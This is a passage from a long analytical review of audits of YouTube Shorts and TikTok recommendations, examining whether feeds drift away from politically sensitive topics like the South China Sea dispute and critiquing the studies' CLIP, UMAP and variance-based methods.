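Most of the evidence on this question comes from the COSMOS Research Center at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. Cakmak and Agarwal co-wrote the main audit, the thumbnail study, the companion paper and the watch-time simulation, and their keyframe comparison adds a third measure. The funders include US and Australian defence bodies, which may help explain the choice of subject but is no reason to doubt the counts.

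In the most recent statement of the claim, also from the centre, Cakmak (2026) argues that recommendations on both long videos and Shorts show "cumulative drift" from the original subject (*Multimodal Analysis of Content Drift and Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Recommendations*, a doctoral dissertation). "Cumulative" doesn't fit the relevance results for South China Sea Shorts very well, because relevance could hardly fall any further after depth 1.

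As of late 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated the test on Shorts. Other groups' recent audits of YouTube cover different parts of the site. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots that opened a video in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign and let autoplay choose the next four. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) collected recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar on computers in Kyrgyzstan.

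Other researchers have studied short videos on TikTok, which uses a different recommender. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found that the feed showed more and more similar videos to users interested in food or beauty care. For war and mental health, it found no evidence that the feed led users into rabbit holes of extreme content. This result concerns extremity, so it doesn't establish whether the feed stayed on the subject of war. Savvas Zannettou, a co-author of *ClipMind*, was also involved in supervising Cosse's thesis, so even the outside work on short videos comes from a small group of researchers. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) is closer in subject, but it studies personalised feeds, whereas the Arkansas audits deliberately removed personalisation.

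An independent check could probably confirm or refute the fall with just 300 seeds and five recommendations each, because nearly all of it comes at the first swipe. People who know the dispute could label the 1,500 recommended videos by hand, and researchers could open the same seeds from Manila and Hanoi as well as Arkansas.

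## Do sensitive topics diverge more than general content?

The published audits of YouTube Shorts don't establish that recommendations leave a politically sensitive subject faster or further than an ordinary one. Cakmak and colleagues measured a fall in relevance, but they scored relevance only for the South China Sea and the Taiwan election, which leaves no ordinary topic for comparison. The most direct comparison is the keyframe study that Cakmak and Agarwal released in September 2025, which concluded that sensitive topics "experience greater divergence, while general content remains more coherent". Their measurements fit that conclusion, but several problems with the comparison could produce the same result even if the recommendation system treated political videos like any others.

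### From 11,000 Shorts to a map

Cakmak and Agarwal collected 500 seed videos about the South China Sea, using search phrases such as "China nine dash line". They collected another 500 by searching for the names of 15 YouTube categories, from "Autos & Vehicles" to "Nonprofits & Activism". They then scrolled through 10 successive recommendations from each seed in an anonymous browser session. This gave 5,000 recommendations per set and, including the seeds, 11,000 Shorts in total.

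The team reduced these videos to still images with PRISM, its own software for finding the frames where a human viewer would notice a change. PRISM cut 664,430 frames to 29,953 keyframes, fewer than three per video. The researchers generated captions with a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that accepts images, and used CLIP and UMAP to map the keyframes and captions.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. At each training step, CLIP received 32,768 images along with their texts and had to work out which text belonged to which image. Training pushed the embeddings of true pairs together and those of false pairs apart. A photograph of a coast guard ship and the words "a coast guard ship"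 should therefore end up with embeddings that point in similar directions. When all embeddings have length 1, the distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The distance is 0 if they point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

CLIP is a sensible choice because it doesn't need a list of possible subjects in advance. However, its embeddings reflect how a picture looks as well as what it is about. A picture of a newsreader discussing the Spratlys might have an embedding close to that of a newsreader discussing football, and a cruise ship might have one close to that of a destroyer. In both cases CLIP would understate the change of topic. It could also overstate the change if a map of the reefs led to an interview with a fisherman.

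Captions only partly solve this. *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP makes little use of text beyond about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words. A caption that first describes a man in a dark suit sitting at a desk could use up most of that before it mentions the map behind him. Cakmak and Agarwal used a larger, open version of CLIP that may handle long captions better, but they don't report how long their captions were.

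They also treat the similar patterns in frames and captions as support for each other. This support is weaker than it seems, because Llama wrote each caption from its corresponding frame, and both then went through CLIP and UMAP. A fault in the collection or the mapping would affect both.

### How much the recommendations spread out

The main results are two measures of spread, each calculated for both the seeds and the recommendations. The ratios below show how many times larger each measure was for the recommendations than for the seeds.

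| Set | Variance: seeds | Variance: recommendations | Ratio | Average distance: seeds | Average distance: recommendations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, captions | 4.29 | 79.13 | 18.4 | 3.50 | 15.63 | 4.5 |
| South China Sea, frames | 4.23 | 89.13 | 21.1 | 3.48 | 16.74 | 4.8 |
| General content, captions | 7.82 | 46.91 | 6.0 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 2.5 |
| General content, frames | 12.86 | 59.69 | 4.6 | 6.11 | 13.32 | 2.2 |

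Measured by average distance, the spread of captions grew 4.5-fold for the South China Sea and 2.5-fold for general content. Variance grew 18-fold and 6-fold, but it is based on squared distances, which makes the gap look larger.

The ratio of recommendation variance to seed variance also depends on how varied the seeds were. For captions, this ratio was about three times as large for the South China Sea as for general content. The South China Sea recommendations had 1.7 times the variance of the general ones, while the general seeds had 1.8 times the variance of the South China Sea seeds, and these two factors multiply to give the threefold gap. For frames, the gap is about 4.5-fold, with a factor of 1.5 from the recommendations and 3.0 from the seeds. In both cases, the seeds that the researchers chose contribute more to the gap than the videos that YouTube recommended.

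### One dispute against fifteen categories

This difference between the seeds is expected, because one set covers a single dispute, with much the same ships, maps and newsreaders throughout, while the other pools fifteen categories, including music, pets, gaming and comedy. A narrow set will nearly always spread out by a larger factor than a broad one, even if both lead to the same recommendations.

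For example, suppose YouTube ignored the seed and recommended videos from one common pool with a caption variance of 60. The ratio would be 60/4.29, or about 14, for the South China Sea and 60/7.82, or about 7.7, for general content. An auditor who looked only at the ratios would conclude that the sensitive topic diverged almost twice as much, although the recommender had treated both sets identically. A narrow topic that isn't sensitive, such as accordion repair, would probably show the same pattern.

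Pooling the categories also hides divergence within general content. A chain of recommendations that goes straight from a chess lesson to a dog on a skateboard has left its subject as completely as one that goes from the Spratlys to the same dog. But the general seeds already include pets and sport, so the dog video falls in a region of the map that other seeds occupy, and the recommendations appear to have stayed close. This would produce the pattern Cakmak and Agarwal observe, in which general recommendations overlap more with their seeds. Their figures don't show whether the recommendations that followed a chess video were also about chess.

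In their larger audit, Cakmak and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for emotion, because the tone of the general seeds left "less room for drift". But neither paper adjusts its comparison for this problem.

The general set also includes some politically sensitive videos, because one of its 15 categories is "News & Politics". If YouTube does treat such videos differently, their presence would make the two sets look more alike than they should. This probably matters much less than the difference in breadth, because it affects only a small part of the general set.

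### Distances measured on a flattened map

Unequal breadth can't fully explain the result, because the recommendations from the South China Sea seeds were themselves more spread out than those from general seeds, by 69% for captions and 49% for frames. If every anonymous session quickly reached the same default feed, the two sets of recommendations should have been about equally spread out. Whether the difference is real depends on what the researchers measured.

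As noted earlier, the reported distances are too large for CLIP embeddings of length 1 and probably come from the UMAP maps. The numbers fit a two-dimensional map very well. For a round, bell-shaped cloud of points with variance v along each of two axes, the average distance between two points is

√(πv)

For the South China Sea recommendation frames, √(π × 89.13) is 16.73, and the reported distance is 16.74. The same calculation gives 15.77 for the captions, against a reported 15.63, and the other six pairs agree to within 6%. The researchers therefore almost certainly measured distances on the UMAP maps.

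UMAP builds its map in two stages. It first extends a radius around each point and links points whose radii overlap, as Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP*. The radius depends on the distance to the point's nearest neighbours, so it is short where points are crowded and long where they are sparse. UMAP then arranges the points on a flat surface, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart until the layout settles.

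UMAP is good at showing which items are neighbours, but it discards much of the information about how tightly packed they were. A dense group and a sparse group can come out at about the same size. Coenen and Pearce write that "cluster sizes in a UMAP plot mean nothing". *χ-SOM*, a paper on mapping chemical compounds, reports a test with one dense and one sparse group in which UMAP failed to show the difference in density at any of the settings tried. McInnes, Healy and Melville, who invented the method, write in *UMAP* (2018) that it may not be the best choice when large-scale structure matters most.

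UMAP also tends to give larger groups more room, and each set here has ten recommendations for every seed. Some of the increase in spread would therefore appear even if the recommendations were exactly as varied as the seeds. This may help explain why the general recommendations in the table appear four to six times as spread out as their seeds, even though those seeds already covered 15 categories. It doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two sets, because both have the same ten-to-one ratio.

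The two sets of videos can be compared only on a common scale, but Cakmak and Agarwal don't state whether they fitted one map to all the videos or a separate map to each set. McInnes, Healy and Melville rescaled their maps before comparing them, because distances depend on each map's overall size. Cakmak and Agarwal also don't give UMAP's settings, which can change the result even within a single map. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023), groups of cells under two conditions appeared equally or unequally dense depending on the number of neighbours set in the software.

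In their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich, McInnes and colleagues advise researchers not to run further calculations on two-dimensional maps. They defend using the maps to explore data and generate ideas, which researchers should then test separately. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often interpret distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances.

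Many of the South China Sea recommendations still fall outside the region of the maps that the seeds occupy, so many of the recommended frames probably looked different from the seeds. This agrees with the thumbnail study and the relevance scores. The maps are much less reliable as evidence that these recommendations diverged more than general ones. Cakmak and Agarwal could check this fairly easily by recalculating the distances from the original CLIP embeddings, which they already have.

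### Keeping some of the topic can increase the spread

If the difference survived that check, the wider spread of recommendations from the South China Sea seeds could mean that YouTube had moved further from the topic, but it could also arise because some recommendations stayed on it.

The law of total variance shows how this works. It splits the variance of a mixed set into the variance inside each group and the variance between the groups' centres. If a share p of the recommendations stays in a topical group with variance v₁, the rest come from a general pool with variance v₂, and the two centres are a distance d apart, then

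Total variance = p v₁ + (1 − p) v₂ + p(1 − p) d²

Suppose a tight topical group has a variance of 4, a general pool has a variance of 45, and their centres are 20 units apart. If no recommendations stay on the topic, the total variance is 45. If 10% stay, the variance within the groups is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 45, or 40.9, and the variance between them is 0.1 × 0.9 × 400, or 36, so the total is about 77. The recommendations are far more spread out, even though more of them stay on the topic.

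| Share staying on the topic | Total variance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45 |
| 5% | 62 |
| 10% | 77 |
| 50% | 125 |
| 80% | 76 |
| 100% | 4 |

Variance is a poor measure of whether recommendations stay on a subject. In this example, a feed that keeps 10% of the topic has almost the same variance as one that keeps 80%.

The numbers are invented, but they are close to the reported caption variances of 79 and 47, so partial retention could explain the real gap. The larger audit doesn't rule this out. Its average relevance was probably too close to zero for 10% of the recommendations to have been highly relevant, but a video can resemble the seeds without being about the dispute. Footage of an American aircraft carrier or a newsreader in front of a map of Ukraine would score low for relevance to the South China Sea and still be close to the seeds in CLIP's embedding space.

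Alternatively, YouTube may have drawn on a wider range of videos after the South China Sea seeds. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could count the recommended frames whose nearest neighbours in the original embeddings are mostly seeds rather than other recommendations, after adjusting for the larger number of recommendations. If a noticeable minority sat among the seeds, partial retention would be the better explanation.

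### Divergence scores and missing tests

The paper describes its Jensen–Shannon score of 0.889 for frames in two conflicting ways. The same table gives a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.708 for captions, and scaled Wasserstein distances of 0.602 for frames and 0.552 for captions. The table's layout suggests that these scores compare the South China Sea with general content. If they compared seeds with recommendations, each of those two sets should have its own scores, but the table has only one score for captions and one for frames on each measure.

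If that reading is correct, the scores do little to answer this question, because videos about a naval dispute differ from videos about music and pets regardless of what YouTube recommends. A high score would be evidence about the recommender only if the calculation left out the seeds, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

The researchers also see the higher scores for frames as a sign that visual framing differs more than meaning between sensitive and general content. But the scores could also be higher because Llama described very different pictures in similar phrases, making the captions more alike than the frames.

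The paper reports no significance tests or margins of error for any of these comparisons. Each set has roughly 15,000 keyframes, but the number of independent observations is closer to its 500 chains, because frames from one video tend to resemble each other and videos in one chain may too. The team could estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 500 chains at random from each set, with replacement, and recalculating the scores. With this many chains, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 18-fold and 6-fold. The missing tests matter more for smaller differences, such as the one between frames and captions.

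### A matched comparison

A better control for the South China Sea would be an equally narrow maritime subject without political content, such as container-ship engineering, coral reef diving or lighthouse restoration. The control seeds should be as spread out in CLIP's original space as the political seeds, and should match them as closely as possible in language, age and view counts. The two subjects should also have as similar a number of Shorts available as possible, since YouTube can't recommend many videos about a subject that few people post about.

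Some of the control topics should be news events. The South China Sea is a political topic, but it also differs from lighthouse restoration because it is topical and often alarming. A volcanic eruption or a shipwreck would also be topical and alarming, but would not involve a contested question. If recommendation chains moved away from the eruption as quickly as from the dispute, political sensitivity would be an unlikely cause.

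Researchers should then score every video for relevance to each subject in the study, rather than pool the controls. This makes it possible to subtract whatever the default feed contains anyway:

Retention = share on the subject after its own seeds − share on the subject after other seeds

Suppose 2% of recommendations are about the South China Sea after seed videos on that dispute, and 0.1% are after all other seed videos. Retention is the difference, 1.9 percentage points. If the figures for reef diving are 2.4% and 0.5%, its retention is also 1.9 points, so the recommender retains both subjects equally. An average relevance curve would show both falling almost to zero, and a reader who saw only the political curve could easily mistake the drop for suppression.

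A single pair of subjects wouldn't be enough, however carefully matched. Any difference could come from something peculiar to reef diving, and adding thousands more seeds on the same two subjects wouldn't fix that. Twenty sensitive subjects and twenty controls, with 100 seeds each and ten recommendations per seed, would produce 40,000 recommendations, less than a tenth of what the larger audit collected. Researchers could then compare the variation between the two groups with the variation within each group.

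## Does showing interest in a topic keep it in the feed?

Viewers who linger on videos about a topic generally get more of them, but on YouTube Shorts lingering seems to have a much stronger effect for broad political subjects than for the South China Sea. The script in the main Shorts audit showed no preference among videos, but Dagtas and colleagues tested a more selective viewer in July 2025.

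### Lingering on relevant Shorts

The team collected 1,000 seed videos on each of four subjects. Two were broad (Russia's and China's roles in the world), and two were conflicts within them (the Russia–Ukraine war and the South China Sea dispute). From each seed, a script followed two anonymous chains of recommended videos to a depth of 50. In one chain, it watched every video for 3 seconds. In the other, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on whether GPT-4o scored the title 0, 1 or 2 for relevance.

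The table shows the area under each relevance curve and the average score per video.

| Subject | Area, uniform viewing | Area, selective viewing | Average, uniform | Average, selective | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader Russia | 8.10 | 15.92 | 0.162 | 0.318 | 97% |
| Broader China | 5.14 | 12.88 | 0.103 | 0.258 | 151% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 | 0.136 | 0.169 | 24% |
| South China Sea | 5.06 | 5.75 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 14% |

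Selective viewing added the equivalent of nearly eight somewhat relevant videos per chain for broader China, but less than one for the South China Sea. Dagtas and colleagues call the overall result a "rapid narrowing of content diversity", which seems too strong. They didn't measure diversity, and even an average of 0.318 means at least two-thirds of the videos were irrelevant.

The South China Sea gain is also the least certain. Its p-value is 0.028, below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test. But the team ran four tests, and a standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The published test statistics correspond to about 220 pairs of chains for broader Russia and 147 for broader China, although the team collected 1,000 pairs for each. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

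All four subjects are political, so if YouTube held back politically sensitive videos as such, selective viewing should have achieved little for any of them. Instead, the gains were uneven, even though the search phrases for broader China included "China military buildup" and "China debt trap diplomacy", which are hardly less sensitive than "ASEAN South China Sea talks". However, both narrow subjects are conflicts, so a policy of limiting conflict footage could produce the same pattern. Testing a narrow subject with no fighting, such as the Confucius Institutes that China funds at foreign universities, would help separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of such a policy.

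### Is YouTube less responsive to narrow interests?

Dagtas and colleagues conclude that the recommender is "less responsive to simulated interest for detailed or complex topics". But a viewer can show interest only in videos that appear. If few relevant Shorts came up, the gain could be small even if YouTube responded fully to every signal.

The team's own numbers limit this objection. With uniform viewing, the area was 5.06 for the South China Sea and 5.14 for broader China, so on average both scripts had about the same amount of relevant material to start with. A simple model can separate this starting material from YouTube's response to it. Let B be the area with uniform viewing and A the area with selective viewing, and suppose that each point of relevance the script sees brings m further points later in the chain. Then

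A = B + mA, so m = 1 − B/A

This gives an m of about 0.60 for broader China, 0.49 for broader Russia, 0.19 for the Russia–Ukraine war and 0.12 for the South China Sea. The same amount of interest led to roughly five times as much new relevant material for China in general as for the South China Sea. The model is crude because it ignores the end of the chain and the signal from the seed itself, but it suggests that a lack of early signals doesn't explain most of the gap.

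However, averages could hide a shortage of signals. If one chain in 20 was entirely about the dispute and the other 19 had nothing on it, the area would still be about 5. The one chain could not gain any more videos on the dispute, and in the others the script would have none to linger on after the seed.

YouTube may also have responded equally to interest in China and interest in the South China Sea, even though the scoring detected a response to only one of them. Suppose the script watches most of a Short about Filipino fishermen near Scarborough Shoal, and YouTube then recommends videos about Chinese aircraft carriers, Taiwan and ports that China has financed in Africa. A script set to watch videos about China would count most of these as relevant and watch them for longer, so YouTube would recommend more. A script set to watch videos about the South China Sea would probably swipe past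 most of them, and YouTube would gradually stop recommending them.

Dagtas and colleagues could check this by rescoring the titles from the South China Sea chains for relevance to China in general. If selective viewing raised that score noticeably, YouTube had probably detected the interest in the South China Sea but treated it as an interest in China.

Labelling errors could add to the gap, because GPT-4o's ratings both guided the script and measured the result. When GPT-4o missed a relevant Short, the script skipped it after 3 seconds, which YouTube could take as a lack of interest. This probably happened more often with the narrow subjects. The word "China" in a title might be enough to mark a video as relevant to China, but a title has to be more specific to reveal a link to the Spratlys.

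Fifty videos may also be too few. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran bots that rewatched and liked videos about gaming or food and followed their creators. On average, TikTok began recommending many more matching videos after about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. The team chose topics common enough for the bots to signal their interest within a reasonable time, so a bot interested in the Spratlys would presumably need longer. Shorts may react faster than TikTok, since relevance for the two broad subjects rose there within 50 videos.

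### Searching before watching

A search lets viewers show interest in something their feed isn't offering. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) needed accounts that TikTok would treat as left- or right-leaning. In a pilot, their accounts passively watched many partisan videos about the 2024 US election, but this didn't produce meaningful political personalisation.

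The researchers then had 20 accounts search for five partisan channels each, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from every channel on each of three days. An account passed their test if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and videos from its intended side outnumbered those from the other. Seventeen accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, 45% of recommendations to the left-leaning accounts were left-leaning, and 41% of those to the right-leaning accounts were right-leaning.

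Yan and Wu credit the searches, which they consider a clearer sign of intent than watching. But they describe the pilot in only a few sentences and give no figures for it. The later method also sent accounts back to the same five channels every day, and that repetition may have affected TikTok's recommendations. Even so, the pilot gives reason for caution in Shorts audits, where watching is the only signal. If a long run of partisan videos didn't produce a political feed on TikTok, one clip about the South China Sea followed by mostly unrelated videos may have little effect on a Shorts feed.

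Searching for a topic and watching videos about it can make even a rare topic common in the feed. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues had accounts on TikTok's mobile app search for a topic and watch 25 of the results. The accounts then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. In the feed of an account that skipped everything, 8.5% of videos were about cooking and 1.5%, or three videos, were about sports betting. Each topic reached 44.5% in the feeds of accounts that showed interest in it, even though TikTok's guidelines restrict gambling content.

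Sports betting was harder to bring back than cooking, however. Some accounts skipped their topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. Compared with accounts that kept skipping, they received significantly more cooking videos in all five runs, but significantly more sports betting videos in only two. This could be because the accounts had few chances to show renewed interest, since a rare topic may almost vanish from the feed after so much skipping and they did not search for it again. TikTok presumably has plenty of sports betting videos to offer once it detects an interest, but it may not have as many about the Spratlys.

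Watching videos on a sensitive topic for longer can be enough to keep it in the feed after a search. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week. Each account made a few searches about depression or loneliness on the first day, then scrolled through 40 videos a day without liking or following anything. Mental health content made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, and about 16–20% for accounts that watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds.

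Jamie and colleagues see the remaining 16–20% as a lasting effect of the first day's searches. Some of it may be TikTok's normal level, since they had no accounts that never searched. They also defined mental health broadly, covering emotional distress and psychological well-being in general, so the result is closer to the one for broader China than to the one for the South China Sea.

### Cooking against climate change

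A topic also competes with a viewer's other interests for space in the feed. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Branislav Pecher and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava ran 68 sock-puppet accounts for up to 16 days. The contested topics were climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. After a day's pause, it spent about an hour a day in the main feed. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every video that a language model, GPT-4.1, classified as matching their interests based on its description and transcript, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

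Thirty-two accounts started by watching 25 videos on cooking and 25 on a contested topic. About 70% of their recommendations soon matched their interests, but almost all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the contested topic after the third day made little difference.

Another 32 accounts started with only a contested topic but liked any cooking videos that appeared later. The table shows how many videos on the contested topic these accounts received. It also shows the combined count for ten common hashtags on each topic, which the team used to measure popularity.

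| Topic | Videos received on the topic | Hashtag count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 22.3 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 0.6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 |

Cooking, with a hashtag count of 177.6 million, came to dominate the feeds of the climate change and vaccine accounts, and it overtook flat earth after about five days. US politics kept a much larger share, rising after the first day to roughly 60–80% of the feed. Cooking made up about 25% of the feed in those accounts, so politics can't have stayed near 80% for long. An appendix gives a lower political share of 39% (3,010 of 7,677 videos), possibly because it counts each video only once.

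The design gave cooking a large advantage. If cooking makes up 8.5% of an unpersonalised feed, as Kaplan and colleagues found, an account would see eight or nine cooking videos in its first 100 and like them all. It might see none about climate change. As cooking videos became more common in the feed, the account would like even more of them. The accounts also selected videos by stance, so one that accepted climate science skipped videos denying it and showed interest in the topic even less often.

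The results therefore show what can happen to the many people who care about the climate and also enjoy recipes, but they don't show that TikTok would drop climate change from the feed of a viewer who skipped the recipes.

Judging by the hashtag counts, popularity is probably not the whole explanation. The count for US politics is 1.4 times that for vaccines, but the politics accounts received about 40 times as many videos on their topic. Flat earth has half the count of climate change, yet the flat earth accounts received over 100 times as many videos on theirs. The researchers' summary of these figures is unreliable. They describe cooking and US politics as similarly popular, although cooking's count is nearly six times as high. They also describe vaccines and flat earth as similar, although those counts differ by a factor of 38.

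Hashtag totals are also only a rough guide to what TikTok had available in September 2025, when these accounts were active. Many of the vaccine videos probably date from the pandemic, whereas people post about US politics constantly.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may treat topics associated with misinformation differently. This is plausible because TikTok's search blocks some queries about climate change. But flat earth, the clearest case of misinformation among the four topics, stayed in the feed longer than vaccines or climate change.

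US politics is probably the most useful comparison for a territorial dispute. Few subjects are more contested, yet TikTok kept recommending it to accounts that showed interest, so controversy alone doesn't remove a topic from a feed. TikTok may recommend other countries' politics less. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), a single TikTok account followed German political accounts and liked flagged posts, but only about 9.7% of its feed was political.

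### Which side the accounts saw

Accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly continued to receive videos from that side, with occasional videos from the other. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts got similar amounts. For other topics, there were often too few videos to compare. Over 15 days, accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines, and those trained on videos debunking the flat earth received eight about that topic. Accounts trained on videos promoting the flat earth mostly received more videos promoting it.

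The remaining four accounts started with videos from both sides of US politics and showed interest in both. Left-leaning videos made up about 85% of the partisan content they received at the start and 90% at the end. The team ran the test in January 2026 and acknowledges that events in the US at the time may explain the imbalance. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, a Republican skew.

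All 68 accounts were new and appeared to be in the US, and the only neutral topic was unusually popular. The accounts also signaled interest much more strongly than most people do, since few viewers like and bookmark everything they enjoy. The exact percentages may also change over time. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* reports that the institute struggled to replicate earlier audits, partly because TikTok changes so quickly.

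### Adding news to real people's histories

A watch history built up over years on YouTube could outweigh a new interest. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tested whether playing extra videos could still change the recommendations. They trained 8,600 sock puppets on the watch histories of 215 real users, then had most of them play videos from 39 news outlets that independent raters considered reliable and politically balanced. The more news the sock puppets played, the more YouTube recommended. One extra video raised the share of news among recommendations to 1.27 times its previous level, and 20 raised it to 2.90 times.

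The researchers then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the US, of whom 1,188 watched enough videos for the analysis. After a week of normal use, a browser extension began playing a news video in the background every ten minutes for one randomly chosen group. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The treatments lasted two weeks, and the extension kept recording for another week.

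In the group with background videos, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations to 16.4% during the treatment, then to 19.0% in the week after it ended. News also rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos people watched, then fell to 8.7%. Neither share rose in the control group during the treatment. The banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants already thought following the news was important (4.05 out of 5 on average).

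A steady signal can therefore shift recommendations even for people with established habits. But the team counted everything from a news channel as news, whether or not it was political. The extra signals brought more news but didn't increase recommendations of political videos from outside news channels. This gives little reason to expect general news viewing to keep a particular dispute in someone's feed.

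Yu and colleagues also compared each day's recommendations with the next day's viewing, and vice versa. An increase of one percentage point in the share of news recommended preceded an increase of 0.16 points in the share watched, while the same increase in the share watched preceded an increase of only 0.02 points in the share recommended. They conclude that recommendations influence viewing more than viewing influences recommendations. However, one day's viewing is a small part of a long history, so a lasting interest probably has a larger effect than the 0.02 figure suggests.

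YouTube's news and political recommendations also became less one-sided. The researchers scored slant with positive numbers for conservative videos and negative numbers for liberal ones. For very conservative users, the average score of recommended videos fell from 0.35 before the treatment to 0.24 afterwards. The average for videos they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46, so the videos they chose were still more partisan than those YouTube recommended.

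In a survey at the end of the treatment, the extra news had no measurable effect on participants' political participation, ability to judge true and false claims, polarisation or support for democratic norms. This isn't very surprising, because the background videos led people to watch only about one more news video per active day, or at most about 14 over the two weeks.

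## Do ordinary YouTube videos also lead from news to entertainment?

In 2019, ordinary YouTube videos (the longer ones shown beside a list of suggestions, as opposed to Shorts) led anonymous viewers from news to entertainment more often than from entertainment to news. Later studies don't settle whether they still do, partly because none of them repeated the measurement.

Huang and Yang (2024), in *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, analysed 1,738,065 pairs of videos from 2019. Each pair was a seed video and its "Up Next" video, the suggestion YouTube ranked first and would usually play automatically when the seed ended. The requests for recommendations were anonymous, so viewing histories couldn't influence the results. Huang and Yang compared the subjects of the two videos using YouTube's 15 categories, which uploaders mostly choose themselves.

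The pairs came from an earlier project by Roth, Mazières and colleagues (2020), *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations*. They started from 684 videos, about half of them connected with the European Parliament elections, and followed YouTube's suggestions to about 89,000 videos. They requested the suggestions for each video about 20 times from internet addresses around Paris. The 1.7 million pairs therefore cover far fewer separate videos, and the news among them probably leans towards European politics.

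### Repetition and redirection

Huang and Yang describe two ways recommendations could reduce how much news people watch. In a "topical filter bubble", YouTube recommends videos from the same category as the one being watched, so a sports fan gets more sport and little else. In "algorithmic redirection", it recommends videos from a different category, so someone who came for news gets comedy.

The strength of repetition varied enormously:

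| Category of the seed video | Chance that "Up Next" was in the same category |
|---|---|
| Cars | 97% |
| Sport | 96% |
| Music | 88% |
| Games | 76% |
| People and blogs | 21% |
| Film | 20% |
| Nonprofits and activism | 12% |
| Travel | 5% |

News ranked ninth of the 15 categories, below entertainment. An entertainment video followed a news video 18% of the time, but a news video followed an entertainment video only 3% of the time.

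### A chain with two categories

These figures cover only one step. To estimate what would happen over many steps, Huang and Yang used a Markov chain, a model that here moves between video categories with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current category.

Suppose there are only two categories. News leads to more news 60% of the time and to entertainment 40% of the time. Entertainment leads to more entertainment 90% of the time and to news 10% of the time. If nₜ is the chance that a viewer is on news after t steps, then

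nₜ₊₁ = 0.6nₜ + 0.1(1 − nₜ) = 0.1 + 0.5nₜ

| Steps | Chance of being on news, starting from news | Chance of being on news, starting from entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 19.4% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% |

The long-run share is the value that stays the same after one more step. Solving n = 0.1 + 0.5n gives n = 0.2, so the share approaches 20% wherever the viewer started.

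News loses viewers in this example even though it usually leads to more news. If 1,000 viewers start out evenly split between news and entertainment, 200 leave news for entertainment at the next step and only 50 move the other way, so the news audience falls from 500 to 350. It stops falling at 200, when 80 people leave and 80 arrive at each step. A category's long-run share therefore depends both on how often it leads to more of the same and on how often other categories lead to it.

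The 22.5% at step five also includes people who left news and came back. The chance of getting five news videos in a row after the first is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Someone who returns to news after two comedy clips may well get a news video on a different topic.

### Three times as much entertainment as news

Using all 15 categories, Huang and Yang estimated long-run shares of 27.2% for music, 16.3% for entertainment, 14.9% for cars, 8.8% for sport and 5.1% for news, which makes entertainment about three times as likely as news.

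Cars were rare in the sample but have a surprisingly large long-run share. A car video was followed by another car video 97% of the time, so a simulated viewer who reached one would watch about 33 in a row on average. The separate long-run shares for cars, sport, pets and travel add up to 25%, but when Huang and Yang merged the four categories into one group, its share was 9.4%. This discrepancy is a good reason not to take the exact percentages literally, and Huang and Yang present them only as relative likelihoods.

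The ratio of entertainment to news was more robust. Merging the rare categories left it close to three, and merging everything except news and entertainment lowered it to about two. Defining entertainment broadly, to include music, sport, games, film and comedy, raised it to nearly nine.

News videos led to entertainment 18% of the time, while entertainment led to news 3% of the time, but much of this imbalance seems to reflect the size of the two categories. That makes it weaker evidence of a pull away from news. If YouTube had ignored the seed and drawn every "Up Next" video at random from a pool that was 16% entertainment and 5% news, news would have led to entertainment 16% of the time and entertainment to news 5% of the time. News viewers therefore got only slightly more entertainment than a random draw would have given them. This comparison is rough because the pool's shares come from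 the same recommendations.

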